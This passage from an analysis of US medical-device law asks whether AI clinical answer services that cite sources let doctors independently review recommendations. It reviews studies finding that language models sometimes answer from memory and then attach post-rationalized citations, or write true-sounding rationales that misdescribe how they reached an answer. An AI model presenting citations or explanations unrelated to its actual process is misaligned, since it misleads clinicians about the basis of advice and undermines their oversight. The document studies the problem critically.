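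Doctors can also check the source to see whether an answer overstates the strength of a recommendation, but this takes closer reading. The 2019 US guideline on preventing heart disease says that low-dose aspirin "might be considered" for certain adults at higher risk. An answer that says these patients *should* take low-dose aspirin has the right drug, dose and patients. A doctor who skimmed the guideline to confirm those three things could easily miss that the answer's wording is stronger.

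Abstracts sometimes leave out details that are in the full paper. The ARISTOTLE abstract, for example, omits the lower apixaban dose. A doctor whose link leads only to that abstract would see no problem with an answer that gives just the usual dose. A researcher who judged support from abstracts, as Jin's annotators did, would also accept the citation.

An outdated guideline can be especially convincing. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it made this an individual decision for people aged 40 to 59 and advised against starting aspirin at 60 or older. The 2016 document would fully support an answer that repeated its advice, so the doctor would have to notice the date and know, or find out, that a newer version exists. The FDA suggests that makers give a guideline's date or version,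 which would help here.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Tests like SourceCheckup measure only support. They detect mismatches that a careful doctor could find by opening the link, but they don't flag a supporting source that is an outdated guideline or an incomplete abstract, which would probably mislead the doctor too. A high support rate can therefore overstate how well citations protect patients.

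### Statements that are true but unsupported

Vendors can reasonably defend low support rates by arguing that most unsupported statements may still be true. GPT-4o's statements were about as accurate when it cited irrelevant passages as when it cited relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues stress that a claim can be correct even if its quotation doesn't fully support it. Doctors don't get perfect citations from people either. Jin and colleagues found citations in published practice guidelines that did not support the guidelines' statements, including some statements about the effects of treatments.

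The defense is strong on accuracy but does little to meet the independent-review criterion. If 95 of 100 statements with irrelevant sources are true, the doctor still has to find the five false ones without help from those sources. Accepting all 100 because the service is usually right is the reliance that Congress wanted to avoid. Looking each one up elsewhere is independent review, but the doctor does it without the software's help, and the exemption requires software intended to enable it. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* similarly treats a claim as unsupported by a source that doesn't address it, however plausible the claim is.

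Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was by physicians' standards. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. A reader therefore could not have used strong source support as a sign that an overview was right. Clinical services may do better, but a vendor would have to measure support and accuracy together to show it.

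The vendors' point is stronger when the doctor already knows the detail that the cited source doesn't support. An obstetrician who reads that low-dose aspirin can be started at 12 weeks of pregnancy can check that from memory. A family physician who asked because they weren't sure when to start it would need the source to support that detail.

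## Tests of whether the model used the sources it cites

A doctor who reads a cited source can tell whether it supports a sentence, but not whether the model used it. Researchers test this by changing the documents they give the model and checking how the answer and its citations change. If the model took a fact from one passage, altering that fact should change the answer, and adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change which passage the model cites. Wallat and colleagues proposed both conditions and tested the second.

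### Planting the model's own words

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. For each question, a keyword search found 30 short Wikipedia passages, and a second model reranked them and passed the top five to Command R+. Command R+ first predicted which passages were relevant, then which ones it should cite. It then wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote the answer again with citations.

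Next, the researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of an unrelated document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't show which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites documents for their content has no reason to cite that document. If the model repeated its earlier statement and cited the altered document for it, the researchers took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

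The new answer contained the old statement in 63% to 70% of runs. In those runs, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is how often planted words attracted a citation in one model answering general-knowledge questions, under the most favorable of three conditions. Other writers have repeated it as a general rate, which the experiment didn't measure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized.

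A misplaced citation is also uncertain evidence that the model answered from memory. The model could have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen its citations by matching words. It could also have answered from memory and still passed the test by citing the best passage. Citing a page about penguins that now ends with "Emperor penguin" isn't absurd, and since Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, it may have added the altered page to its original citation. The pipeline may also encourage post-rationalization, because the model adds citation markers only after drafting the whole answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the planted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Checking this would require looking inside the model.

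### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison with no planted words. They defined the effect of planting as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(model cites the document | words planted) − P(model cites the document | words not planted)

If a model already cites a document for another sentence, researchers who count any citation of that document will find one whether or not they plant words in it. Khan and Bhuyan's model cited such documents in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was between 11 and 20 percentage points.

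The control rate was only 0.2% for random documents. It was zero by design for relevant but uncited documents, which gave the study its main results. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose the most likely next word, it would return to its original answer, without citing that document. So the lack of a control probably doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues' 57% is so much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's figures. Differences in the models, prompts and counting rules are more likely reasons.

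Khan and Bhuyan also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

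They then ran the test on three search agents. Other researchers had trained these agents from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant document that the model had not cited before.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
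| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the original model's rate across all three is closer to one in eight. Its rate on web pages was about one in 35, so these figures are not a safe basis for estimating the rate for medical journals.

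The extra training made no clear difference. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the original model was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. It gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching, so they might cite differently in normal use. But the agents weren't rewarded for citing the passage they had used. A vendor that trains its model to get more answers right can't assume that the model's citations will become more faithful, and OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA doesn't show that its citations are faithful.

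Khan and Bhuyan concede that their results have another interpretation. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and the passage it cited did contain the words once they had been planted. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. So they showed that planted words can redirect about one citation in seven, which is a weaker finding than that one in seven was unfaithful to begin with.

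### Changing the facts in the passages

Researchers can test more directly where an answer came from by changing the answer in the sources. Suppose they edit every retrieved passage on metformin to say that the drug is contraindicated below an eGFR of 50, when the real cutoff is 30. A model that relied on the passages should answer 50. If it still answers 30, the number came from its training, and any passage it cites will give a different number.

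*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this kind of test on six open models, using general-knowledge questions whose answers included a number, usually a year. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and generally rose with size within one family of models. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used a source.

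An automated support checker did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the cited source from answers the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and picks a source that agrees. But in their test, the edited sources disagreed with the model's memory. For one model, the cited passage lacked the stated number in all 35 answers from memory, and the checker missed this. A person who opened the passage would probably have noticed. Their explanation fits ordinary use better, when the label and the model's memory both contain the same number, such as 30, and checking for support can't show which one the model used.

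The rates also depended on how implausible the edit was. When the researchers moved a year by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept its own answer 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. A model that would normally use a passage may reject one that looks wrong, and the test would count this as answering from memory. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model gave both the number in the passage and the number from memory, and flagged the source as apparently mistaken, which a doctor would want to see.

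van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that answering and citing may be partly separate processes, although van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer. If clinical services cite in a similar way, a question about apixaban could attract a citation to any paper that names the drug. The ARISTOTLE abstract names it as clearly as the label does.

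### Medical tests

None of these studies used a clinical product or focused on medical questions, and no one appears to have published a planting or fact-changing test of OpenEvidence or its competitors. Such a test would be hard for outsiders to run because they can't control which passages the model receives, but a vendor could easily run one on its own system.

*MedAgent-R1* reports the closest medical experiment, which replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points in a version trained solely to get answers right, which suggests it had been answering mostly from memory. It fell by 17 points in a version whose training also rewarded well-supported claims. Even that version would have kept most of its correct answers, so it too relied a good deal on memory. Both were small research models.

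In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They edited a document to support a wrong option and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without documents switched to that option.

| Model | Told to put the documents first | Allowed to prefer its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21% | 10% |
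| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 8% |

Both models usually resisted the false document, even when instructed to trust it. The study didn't look at citations, so it can't show whether the models would have cited the document even when they resisted it. It does show that a model made to rely more on its sources will also follow the bad ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a passage apparently caused GPT-4o's mistake about prolactin. If GPT-4o had cited that passage, the citation would have been faithful but the answer still wrong.

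Medical papers may also use "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for searching UK practice guidelines and reports a faithfulness score of 0.995 out of 1 for its best version. The same model scored about 0.35 without any guideline text. A model can't use text it never received, so the score evidently measures how well answers agree with the guidelines.

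### Two readings of "basis"

If a service takes the 2.5 mg apixaban dose for the 78-year-old patient from its model's training and cites the drug label afterwards, a doctor who reads the label has reviewed the evidence for the dose but not what led the software to it. That is enough if "basis" means the evidence for the recommendation (the evidence reading), but not if it means how the software arrived at it (the process reading).

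The statute aims to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software, which favors reading "basis" as the evidence for a recommendation. A doctor who checks the label and applies its dosing rule is relying on the label, regardless of how the software arrived at 2.5 mg.

The statute's wording gives some support to the process reading. It refers to the basis for the recommendations that the software presents, and it would be odd to call a document the basis for a recommendation it played no part in producing. But a strict process reading may exclude too much. Even when a model uses the label, its training influences every word it writes, and no vendor can explain that influence to a doctor. Under the strict reading, every service built on a language model would therefore be a device. Some critics might welcome that, but section 520(o) doesn't exclude any particular technology.

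The FDA guidance can also be read either way. The agency wants clinicians to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", which seems to ask for an account of what the software did. The two readings can coincide for the kidney tool in the agency's examples, because software that matches a patient's record to guideline criteria can show the doctor the same steps it followed. A language model can write an equally clear explanation, such as that 58 kg and 1.6 mg/dL meet two of the label's three conditions, after choosing 2.5 mg in some other way. Every line of this explanation is true, so on the evidence reading it gives the doctor a sound argument to check, although on the process reading it would misdescribe how the software reached its answer. The FDA says that seeing the logic will help clinicians understand the basis, but doesn't make it a condition. It also describes the goal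 as having clinicians rely on their own judgment, which fits the evidence reading better.

Doctors already treat advice from colleagues this way. A doctor who asks a cardiologist about a dose might hear "2.5 mg" immediately and get the reference, the drug's label, later. The cardiologist may have learned the rule from a lecture or a past mistake, and may not remember which. None of this affects whether the label supports the dose, and few people would say that a doctor who then read the label had failed to review the basis for the advice. Holding software to a stricter standard than a cardiologist would need a reason.

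A good reason is that a system looking for a source that agrees with its answer will often find one even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that 90% of a service's answers are right, and that it finds a supporting source for 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a supporting source is right is then

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.93

The source has raised the doctor's confidence only from 90% to 93%. If the service could find support for 10% of its wrong answers, the source would have raised it to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a source deserves less weight when the system chose it because it agreed with the answer.

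This objection largely doesn't apply to the apixaban label, because the label is the standard reference for the dose and the doctor would want to see it however the system found it. The objection is much stronger when an answer depends on weighing many studies. A model trained on older text might repeat the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2016 advice on aspirin, and a search for supporting text could then return the 2016 document instead of the 2022 one that replaced it. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that when a system adds citations after generating an answer, the answer may rest on outdated or incomplete training data.

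A citation chosen after the model has settled on its advice can also hide a bad reason for that advice. If a model favored one drug because its training text included a lot of marketing for it, the doctor would want to know, but the references would show only respectable trials.

Faithful citations would solve only part of this problem. A model that relied on the 2016 document would give the same outdated advice, and the doctor would still need to see the evidence against it. An account of how the developers selected the studies, like the one in the FDA's chemotherapy example, would help. A vendor could explain how its search chooses sources and show the sources that contradict the answer, without proving what happened inside the model. That would answer much of the objection to the evidence reading, but not the concern about hidden reasons.

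### The critique of after-the-fact explanations

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) raised a similar problem with an earlier generation of medical AI. Many FDA-cleared devices performed tasks such as reading images with models too complex for anyone to follow. To explain such a model, developers could train a second, simpler one to imitate its outputs, then give doctors an explanation based on the simpler model. But the device's outputs still came from the complex model, which the simpler one only approximated.

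Babic and colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding," a false impression of knowing how the device works. They added that a tiny change to an image could produce a very different explanation, and that such explanations can make mistakes harder to trace. A simple, plausible rationale can also make doctors overconfident.

Like an explanation from an imitating model, a post-rationalized citation comes after the answer and may have no causal connection to it. But the imitating model's explanation is only about the original model, so it has little value if it gets that model wrong. A drug label is evidence about the right dose whether or not the model used it to produce the answer. The critique is therefore a strong objection to treating citations as explanations of the software, but a much weaker one to treating them as evidence for a recommendation. The warning about overconfidence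 applies to both uses.

Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to stop treating explanations as a strict requirement and instead look at how devices perform when their intended users use them, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They pointed out that many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the trial details because they trust the FDA's approval and the scrutiny of other experts. A cited-answer service outside FDA review lacks that approval. The law exempts decision support from such review partly because doctors can check the basis themselves, so if the service's citations gave only ersatz understanding, doctors would have neither FDA approval nor their own check to rely on.

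*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) came to a similar conclusion a few months later and also favored rigorous validation. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, discussed the proposal for randomized trials in high-risk cases. It also explained that the simpler model is meant to help people understand and question the complex one, which still makes the decisions.

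The case for testing over explanation has limits. A tool can be accurate in tests and still do harm if doctors can't tell when to overrule it, so a slightly less accurate tool that they understand could be better for patients. Babic and colleagues themselves make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they prefer models simple enough for people to follow from the start, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

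### Making citations faithful

A vendor that wanted to satisfy the process reading would have to show which passages affected each statement. The obvious method is to remove a passage and measure the change. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the effect of a document *d* on a claim *c* as

effect = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

If removing the apixaban label cut the probability of "2.5 mg" from 0.95 to 0.30, the effect would be 0.65, and the label clearly mattered. If the probability fell only to 0.94, it would be unclear whether the model had used the label, because it could still have gotten the same dose from another passage or from memory once the label was removed.

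Partly for this reason, removing passages did poorly when Abbas and colleagues used it to detect answers from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. Their best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without all the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even that mostly detected what the model already knew, not whether it had answered from memory. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most warnings a doctor saw would be false alarms.

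These methods can also take a lot of computation. ContextCite used 64 extra runs of the model for each claim, so an answer with 20 statements would need 1,280 extra runs unless the vendor shared runs between statements. The methods also need the model's probabilities for individual words, which aren't available for the leading closed models, so a vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to use these methods. Van Dort and Heuss looked inside the model, which requires even fuller access. They turned down the parts involved in citing, which removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations with only a small loss of accuracy. But this changes how readily a model cites and doesn't show which source it relied on.

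Training may be more practical. *MedAgent-R1* trained a model by giving it credit for a correct answer only if the sources it cited supported every claim in its evidence summary. With this rule, 4.7% of claims lacked a supporting citation, compared with 12.8% when training rewarded support but also credited correct answers without it. Accuracy stayed about the same. The system adds about 8 seconds per query, which a doctor could tolerate for a routine question. The paper acknowledges that this method enforces support but can't guarantee that the evidence influenced the answer, although the 17-point drop suggests that this model relied on its evidence more than the other version did.

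Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They haven't tried this, and a model might learn to ignore planted words without citing its real sources more often.

A vendor could also test a sample of its answers by changing the facts in the retrieved passages, then publish how often the model still answered from memory. This takes little more than some careful editing and a second run for each question. Doctors would then know roughly how often the service produced an answer without using the references beside it, though not which answers those were.

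## Whether clinicians check the sources and catch errors

A doctor who opens the cited source can catch a dose that it contradicts. How much this protects patients depends on how often doctors open the sources and whether reading them would reveal the error.

### Questions outside the doctor's own field

The largest study of how clinicians use a cited-answer service appeared in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. Patel, Finlayson and colleagues analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. But three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company, as the Swiss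 physician Jean Gabriel Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). The study only counted and sorted the questions, so these ties matter less than they would if it had judged the answers.

A language model classified 33.1% of physicians' questions as treatment and management, 14.1% as drug information and 13.9% as diagnosis. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian report for doctors, explains that these shares come from 38.8 million classified questions, not all 271 million. Doctors therefore ask about treatment much more often than diagnosis. Jeannot observes that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so the tools' reliability on treatments and doses is less well known.

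*950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of questions outside the asker's specialty ranged from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency physicians. The top figure probably overstates how unfamiliar the topics were, because emergency physicians treat problems from every field, and a question about a heart attack might count as cardiology. An oncologist who asks about a diabetes drug is a clearer case, since that doctor is less able to recognize a wrong answer and so depends more on the source. OpenEvidence's argument that doctors learn how far to trust it by asking familiar questions is weakest for unfamiliar questions like this one.

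Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote an editorial that *JAMA* published with the study. By Jeannot's account, they warn that a citation is not validation, because it doesn't guarantee that the software interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. They also ask whether AI summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Physicians within ten years of graduation accounted for a share of OpenEvidence use 2.54 times their share of the workforce.

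### How often people look at a citation

The share of answers for which clinicians open a source would bear directly on the legal question. In Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the researcher Azra Bihorac lists this share among the things that clinical AI researchers rarely measure. Bihorac also wants to know whether doctors keep checking sources as their trust grows. Vendors could easily count clicks on their own references, although a click doesn't show that anyone read the page.

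The nearest evidence comes from the general public. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through an online research platform and asked each to type ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw real search results for the answer, while others saw citations from earlier participants' unrelated questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10, and the website recorded whether they hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address.

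Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. More than half of those who saw citations (114 of 197) never checked one. Looking at a source's address counted as checking, so the share who read a source was probably lower. If physicians also checked citations for 10% of answers, one who asked 37 questions a month, the average in the *JAMA* study, would do so for about four of them.

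Clinicians could behave quite differently. They ask about real patients and are responsible for the result, so they have more reason to check than people paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked. They also have less time. The 10% figure is a reason to measure clinicians' habits directly, but it can't replace that measurement.

Ding and colleagues report that people gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations than to answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than real ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. So a citation can increase trust in an answer without being read, and some of that increase doesn't depend on what the source contains. Citations that vendors offer as a way to review the software's advice could therefore increase reliance on the software among users who never open them.

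Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers had predicted this from a theory that people monitor what they don't trust, so doubt may have led participants to check. With random citations, checking could also have lowered trust by revealing an irrelevant web address. Those answers had a mean rating of 7.55 after a check, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Even this brief check seems to have removed the trust that a random citation added, but the comparison uses few answers, and the people who checked were not a random group.

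If doctors check less when they already trust an answer, they will tend to miss the errors that look most plausible, such as the one in the apixaban answer that cites the ARISTOTLE trial.

### The work that checking takes

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) divides verification into levels of increasing difficulty. The first is to confirm that a source exists and contains the claim. The second is to judge whether the model interpreted the source properly, including its limitations, exclusion criteria and any conflicting findings. The last is to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits the patient. Ashoo considers the first level straightforward, the second slow, and the last more than most doctors have time for.

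If a doctor has to read the studies, weigh them and reach a conclusion to know whether the software's conclusion is right, the software has saved little work. This objection is strong for advice that combines several studies, but weaker for a dose that the drug label states outright, because most of the work there is finding the right section, which the software has done. Checking a dose through a link to the label can take much less work than looking it up unaided, while twelve links to trials may not reduce the work of checking.

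*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI output more as it becomes harder to verify, and that nonspecialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. Both findings apply to a doctor asking about a topic outside their own field, because the topic is unfamiliar and the papers are harder to judge.

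### Physicians who received wrong advice

Automation bias long predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease consultations, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

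The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect more precisely. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

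| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In both studies, the clinicians already had the evidence a specialist would examine to reach an independent opinion: the electrocardiogram or the mammogram. They didn't have to click a link or pay a publisher to see it, but many still accepted the wrong answer. Showing the source on the screen, as the best cited-answer designs do, lets clinicians judge independently but doesn't ensure that they will.

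The comparison has limits. Reading a mammogram depends on perception, so a suggestion can change what a radiologist sees. A suggestion is much less likely to make a clinician read "30" on a drug label as "45." The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, probably far more often than those of a good clinical service. The effect of this difference is uncertain, though readers who see fewer errors have fewer chances to become suspicious and may become less careful.

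Trials with language models are closer to the case of typed questions. Ashoo describes a randomized trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received error-prone advice from a model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. The investigators concluded that neither the training nor access to standard medical resources protected the physicians from the model's errors.

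That last finding bears on Criterion 4 because the doctors could have looked things up. It should also concern vendors that plan to rely on user education. But all the doctors in the trial had received the training, so the trial can show only that training didn't prevent the problem. Untrained doctors might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a model's help when they have had such training. However, training could help doctors use good advice without making them better at recognizing bad advice.

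Junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, also described by Ashoo. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Experienced doctors would presumably catch more, as they did in the mammogram study.

None of these experiments was designed to compare cited answers with uncited ones. They show that physicians often accept wrong advice, but not how many more errors physicians would catch with a link to the right passage. Ashoo adds that there is little direct evidence on a harder case, in which every citation is accurate but the model combined the sources incorrectly.

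### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI outputs don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its written reasoning and analysis. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were usually no better than their first, and some were worse. Seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The odds ratio was about 46 before they saw it and 54 afterwards.

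Those numbers are very uncertain, with confidence intervals that run from about 6 to several thousand. The outcome also combined diagnoses that got worse with those that stayed the same, although a physician who ignores a bad suggestion and keeps the original diagnosis has not been misled. The participants tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have noticed a problem but could not work out the right diagnosis.

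Citations may work better than rationales for doctors who open them, because they lead to text the model didn't write. Vendors should be careful about placing a fluent rationale above the references, because it may satisfy a doctor who would otherwise have read the sources.

### Recommendations that are missing

The errors described so far were in what the software said, but the NOHARM benchmark also looked at what it left out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 cases in ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale that reflected both how appropriate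 it was and how much harm a mistake could do. An automated grader then compared each system's advice with the ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score. Palmer reported the July 2026 results.

| Systems | Share of cases with a severe error |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health | 2.9% to 5.4% |
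| 20 general models | 8.9% to 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The last figure, from Wu and colleagues, is for a hypothetical doctor who takes no action. This comparison matters because patients can wait a long time for a specialist, and even the worst model was better than inaction. The differences among the four clinical services were not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence so far that services built for doctors give safer treatment advice than general chatbots. However, the researchers ran these tests through automated access provided by the companies. When they typed cases into the products by hand, as a doctor would, the scores were lower wherever they could compare the two. They ran the tests at different times, so updates could explain some of the gap. The rates also describe selected, difficult cases, not everyday questions. The researchers didn't evaluate citations,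 so it's unclear from the results whether the references contributed to the better scores.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something it should have. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a simple urinary tract infection, for which a good plan includes a urine test, a suitable antibiotic, and advice on when the patient should seek further care. Suppose a service names the right antibiotic and cites a current guideline, but doesn't say when the patient should seek further care. The doctor can open the guideline and confirm the drug, but no citation points to the missing advice because the answer has no sentence about it.

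Two measures from the study make the limitation clearer:

precision = appropriate actions recommended / all actions recommended

recall = appropriate actions recommended / all appropriate actions

The researchers also weighted precision and recall by severity. Citations help a doctor check precision, by checking whether each recommendation has good support. To check recall, the doctor needs to know the full list of appropriate actions. In NOHARM that list came from specialists, whose advice is what the doctor was looking for. Nearly all the systems did worse on recall, which citations do less to help check, than on precision.

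As a rough calculation, assume that 80% of severe errors are omissions and that each affected case has one error. If a service made severe errors in 5.4% of cases, and a doctor opened every link and caught every harmful recommendation but no omissions, severe errors would remain in about 4.3% of cases. Real doctors would catch some omissions from their own knowledge and others by accident, because a guideline opened to confirm an antibiotic may also mention warning signs the AI left out. A link to the relevant section of a guideline makes this more likely than a link to a single drug trial.

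The grader was strict about omissions, often penalizing a system for leaving an action implied. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told, so some of these gaps would never affect a patient. But as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one. A full set of working references can make an incomplete answer look even more complete.

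Having a second model review the answer may reduce omissions more than adding references does. In the same study, combinations of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, as long as a strong model went last. This could make a service safer, but like Doximity's physician reviews, it wouldn't help the treating doctor review the basis of an answer.

### Physicians who left out good advice

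The NOHARM paper also includes a randomized trial of 101 practicing physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. Some never used the AI, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The chat transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than either their own work or the model's.

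Doctors who leave out much of what the software recommends are evidently not relying primarily on it. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and vendors could fairly use it in their defense. Some of these doctors may have disagreed with the advice or thought it too obvious to write down, and a scoring system that rewards coverage would give them lower scores in either case.

The two sets of results are compatible, though. Doctors who had trouble telling good advice from bad would accept some bad advice, as in the other trials, and pass over some good advice, as in this one. Congress's idea that professionals should review the basis of a recommendation is meant to address that problem, because a doctor who checks a sound source has grounds to accept good advice as well as to reject bad advice. The trial can't show whether citations would have had this effect, because GPT-5.4 was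 a general chatbot and, although physicians with a free choice of tools could pick a clinical service, the researchers didn't test what they did with its references.

### What the software enables and what clinicians do

A vendor can object that this evidence is irrelevant because the statutory test is what the maker intends the software to enable, not what clinicians do with it. On this reading, software can meet the test even if clinicians never open most of the sources it cites. The American Hospital Association made a similar objection in 2019.

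The objection is right about the basic test. If legal status depended on clinicians' diligence, the same software could be exempt in one hospital and a device in another. Requiring clinicians to catch errors reliably would also exclude far too much software. Radiologists missed wrong suggestions even with the mammogram in front of them, so most kinds of decision support would probably fail, including the guideline-based tools that the FDA gives as examples of exempt software.

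The FDA already uses predictions about clinicians' behavior to interpret the statute, since it cited automation bias in its rules on single answers and urgent decisions. If the agency can presume that a clinician with no time won't review the basis of a recommendation, a critic could ask why it shouldn't presume the same about a clinician with two minutes and 33 references.

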